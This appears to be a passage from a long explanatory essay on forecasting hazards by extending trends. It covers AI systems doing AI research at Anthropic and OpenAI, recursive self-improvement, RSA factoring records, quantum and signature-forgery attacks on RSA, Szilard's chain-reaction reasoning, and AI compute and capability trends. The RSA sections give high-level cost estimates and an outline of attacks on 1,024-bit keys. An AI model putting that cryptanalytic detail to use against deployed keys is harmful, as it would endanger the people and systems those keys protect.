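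Causal explanations are also generally suspect because they usually leave something out. Researchers can list the forces they know about and how each might run out. They have a much harder time listing the methods that nobody has invented yet, or the less visible pressures, such as profits, that lead people to look for them. A forecaster who adds up only the known forces will therefore tend to predict a slowdown too soon. The lithography experts made this mistake, while the component count reflected the improvements they had not foreseen.

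How much weight this argument deserves depends on how often such explanations raise false alarms. Take a 20-year-old trend, which has a 20 percent chance of ending within five years under Lindy's law. Suppose experts announce a limit in 60 percent of cases where the trend really is about to end, and in 30 percent of cases where it is not. After an announcement, the chance of an end within five years is

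(0.2 · 0.6) / (0.2 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.3) = 0.33

The warning raises the estimate only from 20 to 33 percent. If experts gave false alarms in 5 percent of cases, it would raise the estimate to 75 percent. These invented rates illustrate why an identified obstacle with no known way around it should count for much more than a vague feeling that growth must stop.

The argument from incomplete explanations applies best when the hidden causes of a trend persist. For example, profits and competition kept chipmakers searching for new methods through every change in transistor design. Yudkowsky's case is different because the researchers themselves change, and past growth contains no information about how AIs would perform as researchers.

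### AI that works on AI

By 2026 this change had partly begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's own research and development AI performs. The index runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, worked at that level on 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

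Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, which it grouped into 542 categories at several levels of detail, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

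A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when a share p of the work becomes s times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the 26 percent took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of all the work in which it at least collaborates, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had already reached this kind of limit by June, because Claude was writing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

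METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). According to his summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

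AI agents at OpenAI are also improving but still need people. The company's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 35 percent for launching them.

If METR's central estimate is right, Yudkowsky's qualitative prediction has held up so far. The people and tools doing the research changed, and the pace changed in the direction he expected. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from October 2025 would have been about a year behind by October 2026. However, the evidence covers one company over a short period, and AI was not the only change, since leading companies were also adding staff and computing power.

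### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Faster progress need not lead to still faster progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of researchers, the training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms, while new ideas become harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself if

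r · e · k > 1

Here r, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. How much research effort rises with AI capability is e, and how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency is k. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that r is 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year, and that k is 6.5. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

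Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points over the relevant period, which gives ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent a point. To reach 15 percent a point, the engineers would have had to become about 11 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening.

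The conclusion is sensitive to r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate they list, and research effort still triples, r becomes ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, and it does not show that one has begun.

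METR's twofold speed-up is consistent with either possibility. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model but also separates the strength of the feedback from the speed of progress. In that model, a self-amplifying process can start before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without such a process. Someone looking only at the graph could therefore miss the start of self-amplification, which is the change that matters most for extrapolating the trend.

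An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one. Even if that step becomes free, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps most where results are easy to check. They also warn that some algorithms help only at larger scales, so a shortage of computing power could hold back capability even while algorithms keep improving. Progress might also be fastest in narrow skills such as coding and mathematics, with less effect on the rest of the economy.

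People could also deliberately change the pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for leading companies to coordinate on slowing development, and Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if they do.

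## Two hazard forecasts whose outcomes are known

Cryptographers forecast the breaking of RSA encryption by extending a steady trend in the size of the numbers that computers could factor. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb in 1933 by working out how a chain reaction might run, though no trend in explosives pointed to it. Enough has happened since to check each forecast against the four steps.

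### Why longer keys are harder to break

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, protects digital signatures and the certificates that identify websites. Each public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product (factoring) is very slow. Anyone who factors the product can forge the owner's signature or read messages meant for the owner.

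The obvious way to factor a number is to try every possible divisor up to its square root, which takes ten times as long for every two digits added to the number. Better methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. For example, 10² − 3² = 91, so the factors of 91 are 10 − 3 and 10 + 3, or 7 and 13. To find such squares for a large number, a computer collects many smaller numbers that have only small prime factors and multiplies them together in the right combinations. These smaller numbers become rarer as the key gets longer, so the search takes longer.

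The fastest published method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve, which dates from 1988. Its running time for a number n grows roughly in proportion to

L(n) = e^(1.923 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 7.5 million times as much work as a 512-bit key, and a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one.

### Key lengths from two trends

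Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned growth in hardware and progress in algorithms into recommended key lengths for each year up to 2050. They began with DES, an older American encryption standard, and assumed that it had been safe enough for businesses until 1982. Breaking it took about 500,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is the work of a machine that carries out a million instructions a second for a year. The amount of work that should be out of an attacker's reach in a later year y is then

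W(y) = 500,000 · 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) · 2^((y − 1982)/10)

The first power of two represents computing power per dollar, which they expected to double every 18 months. The second represents attackers' budgets, which they expected to double every ten years, as the US gross national product had done. Together these make W grow about 200-fold per decade.

They also assumed that better algorithms would halve the work of breaking an RSA key every 18 months. Over the previous 25 years, more than a dozen separate algorithmic improvements had together contributed about as much as hardware. Their baseline was a 512-bit number that researchers had factored in 1999 with less than 10,000 MIPS-years of work.

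For 2020, W is 2.94 × 10^14 MIPS-years. Twenty-one years of better algorithms multiply what that work can achieve by 2^14, so a safe key has to be about 5 × 10^14 times as hard to break as the 512-bit number was in 1999. According to the formula for L, such a key has 1,881 bits. The same calculation gives 1,028 bits for 2002 and 1,369 for 2010.

These lengths are lower bounds for safety, and Lenstra and Verheul warned readers not to treat them as predictions of when keys would fail. They deliberately underestimated the attacker's work because they thought secret research was probably years ahead of published records. The largest key-sized number that anyone has publicly factored, in 2026, has 896 bits, which is about the length they recommended for 1998. Their margin has lasted more than 25 years, at least against public attacks.

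### A date for each record

Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, used the same kind of reasoning to project when the record would reach a given size. The logarithm of the sieve's running time is roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of digits, if one ignores a term that changes slowly. If computing power grows exponentially, the cube root of the record should therefore rise along a straight line. Brent fitted one to the records from 1964, when the largest had 20 digits, to 2000, when it had 155:

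D^(1/3) = (Y − 1928.6) / 13.24

D is the number of decimal digits and Y is the year. The cube root of 232 is 6.145, and multiplying that by 13.24 gives 81.4, so the line reaches 232 digits at about 2010.0.

| Number | Digits | Date on Brent's line | Date factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 232 | 2010.0 | December 2009 |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 2010.9 | December 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2012.0 | February 2020 |
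| RSA-260 | 260 | 2013.1 | September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 2014.2 | September 2026 |
| A 1,024-bit key | 309 | 2018.1 | Not publicly by 1 December 2026 |

After ten years the line was accurate to within weeks, but it then rose far above the actual records. By September 2026 it had reached 407 digits, while the record was 270. The unsigned monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed that 896-bit number as the public record on 1 December.

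Brent offered the extrapolation only "for what it is worth", and his paper also gave a more cautious estimate that faster hardware alone would add three or four digits a year. The fitted line implied six or seven in the near future. The difference came from better algorithms, and he thought the large gains of the 1990s were unlikely to be repeated. Between December 2009 and September 2026 the record rose by 38 digits, or about 2.3 a year, which is slower than even his estimate for hardware.

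The main reason was probably a lack of effort. By the formula for L, RSA-896 is about 40 times as hard to factor as RSA-768. If computing power per dollar had doubled every 18 months in between, the same budget would have bought over 2,000 times as much computation. Computing power may have grown more slowly, but few people had a reason to spend much on a record. Factoring RSA-250 took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The team did it to inform recommendations on key length.

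Two factoring records set in 2026, neither of which used a fundamentally new algorithm, show how much capacity had gone unused. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260 with the number field sieve, after AI coding agents helped him move the program to graphics processors (GPUs). The job took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with help from Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the GPUs he used as idle. The calculation ran for ten days and used about 30 GPU-years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*.

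A record is therefore only a lower limit on what an attacker could do. By the formula, a 1,024-bit key would be about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. That would take about 900 GPU-years, or five months on 2,048 GPUs if memory and communication caused no problems. Weis warned that organisations with large data centres are increasingly able to attack such keys. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found two ways to attack these keys with fewer resources, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits remained secure.

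### An attack that avoids factoring

Lenstra and Verheul explicitly assumed that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring its keys. In 2026 researchers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria described an exception, an attack that forges signatures without finding the key's prime factors. The attacker first gets temporary access to a device or service that applies the private key to any number it receives. Using the answers and a variant of the number field sieve, the attacker can later forge signatures without further access.

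The attack takes about 2^65 operations for a 1,024-bit key, compared with 2^80 for factoring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. The researchers carried it out in about 1,380 core-years, whereas factoring the key would take 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026).

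Most common uses of RSA are not at risk, because they add structured padding to each message before signing it and so never give an attacker the necessary responses. Against one exposed system, the attacker would need about 2^43 responses, roughly a day's traffic for the internet company Cloudflare. The work had not yet passed peer review. But someone who watched only the factoring record would have had no warning of the attack.

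A fast factoring method for ordinary computers would be a much larger surprise. Rumours that an AI company had found one circulated in November 2026, but no company has published such a method, and the rumour's best-known source withdrew his comment, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026).

### Shor's algorithm and a different machine

Brent, like Lenstra and Verheul, left quantum computers out of his forecast, although the mathematician Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that they could factor large numbers quickly. Shor's algorithm finds the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 1, which has length 4. Raising 2 to half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of that, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15.

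The cycle for a real key is too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. It can calculate the remainders for all those values together and then make them interfere, as waves do, so that the wrong cycle lengths mostly cancel out.

Longer keys offer little protection against this method. In Gidney's (2025) design, from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the number of basic operations by about six, from 1.1 billion to 6.5 billion. The number of idealized, error-free qubits rises from 742 to 1,399. On an ordinary computer, the same change multiplies the work by a billion.

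Real qubits do make errors. If one operation in a thousand fails, as designers often assume, 6.5 billion operations produce millions of failures. Engineers therefore plan to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and correct errors as they occur. The number of physical qubits depends on how well this works, and estimates of it have fallen quickly:

- Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million physical qubits. Their design used about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion operations.
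- Gidney's 2025 design needs fewer than a million physical qubits and takes less than a week. It assumes the same error rate and speed as the 2019 design, so the saving comes from better algorithms and error correction rather than better hardware.
- The French company Alice & Bob estimated in 2026 that 22,593 qubits could do it in 3.14 days. Its "cat qubits" store information in trapped light and strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

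The last estimate is the least reliable. It assumes that a qubit suffers the suppressed kind of error once in a hundred years, but Alice & Bob has reported an average of 44 minutes between such errors for a qubit of a particular size, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. With one such error an hour, the requirement doubles to about 45,000 qubits, and nobody has built a working machine of either size. The preprint has not passed peer review, and CHIP's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) notes that the company has a commercial interest in the result.

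Extending a line through these three estimates would be a mistake. The requirement fell by a factor of nearly 900 in about seven and a half years. At that rate the attack would need less than one qubit by the late 2030s, which is impossible because the machine has to hold the numbers it is working on. The third estimate is also for a different type of hardware, so the points do not describe progress on one machine.

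The records set by quantum computers are no better a basis for forecasting. Quantum computers still cannot factor 21 without shortcuts that rely on knowing the answer, according to Cook's *New RSA number factored*. In elliptic-curve encryption, a related method, the largest key broken on quantum hardware grew from 6 bits in September 2025 to 15 bits in April 2026, according to Project Eleven (2026), a security company that awarded a prize for the result. Real elliptic-curve keys have 256 bits, and attacking them will require large-scale error correction, which these small demonstrations do not test.

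To estimate when a quantum computer could break RSA, a forecaster has to ask when somebody will build enough qubits, with low enough error rates, and keep them working together for days. Each is an engineering question with its own evidence. People responsible for encryption have to act before the date is known, because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. The US standards agency NIST plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. These deadlines do not depend on knowing when a suitable quantum computer will exist.

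### Explosives before and after 1945

Explosives improved very slowly before the atomic bomb. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder in about the ninth century, and it releases about half as much energy per kilogram as TNT. The best chemical explosives of the 1890s released about 1.7 times as much as TNT, a little more than a threefold improvement in a thousand years.

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Per tonne, it released about 3,400 times as much energy as TNT and 2,000 times as much as the best chemical explosive. At a threefold improvement every thousand years, a 2,000-fold gain would take about 6,900 years. In its survey of sudden jumps, AI Impacts similarly estimated that nuclear explosives represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress. The Farmer and Lafond formula,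 fitted to the record of earlier explosives, would have given this jump a probability of practically zero.

Whether there was a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons delivered more energy per dollar than conventional explosives, though its evidence was weak. A military planner who tracked cost might have seen nothing unusual in 1945. But a single aircraft could now destroy a city, because nuclear weapons delivered more energy per unit of weight.

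Physics explains both the slow trend and the size of the jump. A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, which yields a few electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms) per atom. Splitting a uranium nucleus yields about 200 million electronvolts. No improvement in chemistry could have closed that gap, so nobody could have used the record of chemical explosives to predict when or whether somebody would cross it.

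### Szilard's reasoning

In September 1933 *The Times* reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the technique physicists mostly used at the time, which was to bombard atoms with electrically charged particles. Nuclei repel these particles, so nearly all of them miss, and the experiment uses far more energy than it releases.

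Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in London, read the report and thought of another one. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and because it has no charge, a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. In general, if each reaction causes k others, the number of reactions after n generations is

N = k^n

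If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, there are about 2.4 × 10^24 fissions in total after 80 generations, enough to split nearly a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb each generation lasts about a hundredth of a microsecond, so all 80 take less than a microsecond. Szilard saw that a chain reaction could make an explosive, applied for a patent in 1934, and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

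Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, or whether any would. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. In December 1938, with his confidence at its lowest, he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent no longer needed to be maintained. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin made the discovery he lacked, that neutrons split uranium, and Szilard withdrew his letter in January.

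Once physicists knew the element, they could begin to quantify the hazard. In March 1939 Szilard and others found that each nucleus that split released about two neutrons. A year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235 would sustain an explosion. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times their estimate, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

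None of this predicted when a bomb would be built. The bomb was ready in 1945 because the US government decided to spend about $2 billion on it, and nobody could have derived that decision from nuclear physics. The case is also weak evidence of how often such reasoning succeeds, because Szilard is famous for having been right and few people remember the inventors who foresaw dangers from mechanisms that never worked.

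### How the four steps fared

In the RSA forecasts, the first step failed after a decade, when the record fell behind Brent's line. Converting computing work into digits was much more reliable while the method stayed the same. The formula for L predicts that RSA-896 takes 2.6 times the work of RSA-260, and the two teams' figures differ by a factor of about 2.2. Shor's algorithm would end this relationship, because the size of an ordinary computer would no longer determine which keys an attacker can break.

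Cryptographers also had an exact danger level, which is rare in hazard forecasting. A 1,024-bit key fails when somebody can factor a 309-digit number, although the signature attack set a lower level for some systems. The fourth step held by definition, because any technique that factors a key also exposes whatever the key protects.

With explosives, the first two steps failed together when nuclear explosives released thousands of times as much energy as chemical ones of the same weight. The danger level was reasonably clear, because conventional bombing had already shown what it took to destroy a city. In March 1945, about 1,700 tons of incendiaries burned much of central Tokyo. The fourth step failed because nuclear explosives produced radiation and fallout as well as blast and fire. No chemical explosive of any strength had produced radiation or fallout, so a graph of energy could not have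 predicted them.

When Szilard heard that uranium splits, he already knew from his earlier reasoning that the important measurement was how many neutrons it gives off. Forecasters of quantum attacks have a similar quantity to watch, and a better idea than he had of the level that matters. Gidney's design needs about 1,400 logical qubits that can perform billions of operations with almost no errors, so progress towards that level is better evidence about the threat to RSA than the next factoring record.

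## AI compute and capability trends through changes of method

Cryptographers have a formula that converts computing work into the length of key it can break. AI forecasters have nothing so exact. They must estimate from past models how fast the resource is growing and how much capability it buys. Four changes of method since 2010 show how well such estimates hold up:

- Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took over image recognition after a network called AlexNet won a major contest in 2012.
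- The transformer appeared in 2017 and became the standard design for language models.
- Training on human feedback became standard in 2022. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer.
- Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. Developers train them by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many problems and the successful attempts become more likely, so that it learns to work through a problem at length before answering.

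### Training compute

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI and colleagues divided the history of training compute into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's law. With deep learning, the doubling time fell to about six months. From late 2015, companies also built a separate class of models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute, and the compute used for these models doubled about every ten months.

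Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. Its 90 percent range is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, so growth over two years could be from 16-fold to 36-fold. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Deep learning changed the slope of this trend because it gave people a reason to buy far more computing power. Human feedback and reasoning training have not visibly changed the slope. The first of the four steps has held since 2020 through both changes.

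The growth came from more chips, better chips and longer training runs, but run length is close to its limit. Training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake them. If training time had stayed constant, compute would have grown by a factor of 5/1.4, or about 3.6, a year, doubling every 6.5 months.

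Companies could make up the difference by using more chips. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown because most AI chips still belong to others. Epoch AI points out that the two companies' growth will depend much more on total chip production once they hold a larger share of the chips.

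### Computation outside the training total

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was clearly more capable, so a forecaster who used training compute to rank the two models' capabilities would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI had gained more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

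Reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal while barely changing total training compute. If the compute used for reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute, a developer can multiply it by 100 and only double the total. After that, it can grow no faster than the whole budget. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that capability growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute, and includes a scenario in which the slower pace of earlier years returns by the end of 2026.

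Training compute also leaves out the computation a model performs when people use it. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Generating text takes about two per parameter for each token. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A 500-token answer from it takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and a 50,000-token answer takes 100 times as much. The longer answer may solve a problem the shorter one could not, but the training compute is the same for both.

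Companies' experiments are missing too. Final training runs account for only a minority of companies' R&D compute spending, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

These omissions mattered less in 2023, when pre-training was most of the computation behind a new model's abilities. Training compute can still follow its old trend, but it now accounts for a smaller part of a model's capability. A better basis for forecasting would include separate compute figures for reinforcement learning and for running the model, which companies rarely publish.

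### How much better algorithms add

Some forecasters instead use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Estimates of this gain vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Cunningham and colleagues use a factor of about three but also list an estimate of ten.

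With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year using the lower of those two figures and 50-fold using the higher. After two years, it has grown 225-fold or 2,500-fold.

Estimates of the gain disagree partly because it depends on model size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested some improvements on small models and surveyed the literature on others. Together, these improvements accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, whereas the earlier estimate implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch from the older LSTM network design to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

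For example, suppose the old design's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, and the new design's falls in proportion to C^(−0.06). If they are equally good at C = 1, the old design needs C^1.2 to match the new one at C, so the efficiency gain is C^0.2. The same change in design therefore gives a 16-fold gain at a million times the starting compute and a 100-fold gain at ten billion times.

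This is direct evidence for Kosoy's doubt that one relation between compute and performance can hold across different algorithms. Forecasters also cannot simply multiply a gain measured at one scale to predict performance at another.

Estimates also differ because researchers measure different kinds of performance. Accuracy at predicting text doesn't reflect most of the benefit of human feedback and reasoning training. Scores on practical tests reflect that benefit, but they also improve when developers choose better training data, and some researchers count those gains separately.

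### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters need a measure of capability to see the effect of the compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the most influential one, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans rather than the model.

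METR first collects software tasks, from looking up a fact to training a classifier, each with a program that scores the result. It then pays software engineers to attempt them, usually about four per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks this did not produce a usable time, so an expert's estimate replaces it. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

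ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Half the attempts succeed when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes, or 64 minutes if α is 6 and β is 1. With the same values, the 80 percent horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β), or about 24 minutes.

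Under the formula, the horizon grows exponentially if α rises by the same amount each year while β stays fixed. METR fits the curve without using the models' release dates, so the fit does not require α to rise steadily.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The change of tasks caused some of the apparent acceleration. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent.

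In March METR corrected its analysis again, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but had little effect on the growth rate. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days. Cutting the last value by 20 percent lengthens the doubling time to 99 days.

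The suite's ceiling is a greater problem. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the model failed few of the tasks. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above that are unreliable.

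### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software. It uses a statistical method from the family that schools use to score pupils who have sat different exams. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. A model's expected score on a test depends on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty, so models can be compared even if they were given different tests. But a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

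Epoch AI estimated that the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. *Trends in AI* reports a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's date is five months before the first reasoning models, so they may not explain the whole change, though a date fitted to so few models could easily be off by some months.

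Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, five ECI points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to other recent estimates of about four months. At 6 points a year, it would double every ten months.

The second of the four steps therefore did not hold at a constant rate. Training compute grew fivefold each year both before and after 2024, but capability grew about twice as fast afterwards. Since fivefold growth is 0.7 powers of ten, each tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of about 9 ECI points at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one. Someone who applied the slower rate in September 2024 would have predicted a gain of 12 points over two years instead of 28. By Naam's rule, that 16-point difference corresponds to underestimating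 the time horizon by a factor of about nine.

### Whether a new slope counts as stability

Both measures kept rising through the change of method, which supports Alexander's argument that progress continues when a new technique takes over. But the rate of progress changed, although he expected it to stay the same.

The difference between these growth rates has a large effect on hazard forecasts. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and extends each growth rate for two years. The last column gives the time until the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

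| Basis | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 158 hours | 4.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 570 hours | 2.6 years |
| Recent estimates | 4 months | 64-fold | 770 hours | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 3,600 hours | 1.8 years |

Every row extends a line through METR's data, but the highest forecast for 2028 is 23 times the lowest. Farmer and Lafond's error formula cannot narrow this range, because it assumes a single underlying growth rate. If the rate changes with the method, a forecaster has to know which method will be dominant and how fast it will improve, even though extrapolation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

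A trend whose slope has doubled is still stable enough to predict that capability will keep rising and to give a rough range of dates, which in the table spans little more than two years. It is too unstable to support a single date, or a claim that defenders will have as much time as the long-run average suggests.

Forecasters may also be slow to recognise a new slope. In January 2026, almost two years after the break Epoch AI identified, Cotra was still unsure whether the faster growth was real. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours as a compromise. Opus 4.6 reached about half of her median within weeks. Extending the doubling time since 2024 from Opus 4.5 would have given about 120 hours by the end of 2026. METR's task suite could not have distinguished these three forecasts, since all of them are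 above its ceiling.

The slope may have changed again since October 2025, if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, but warned that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

METR credits most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. This matters for extrapolation because growth in spending has to slow eventually, while help from AI could keep growing.

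### A forecast that growth would flatten

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from February, argued that METR's data fit a levelling-off at least as well as exponential growth. They took 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-curve:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ1 · d + δ2)))

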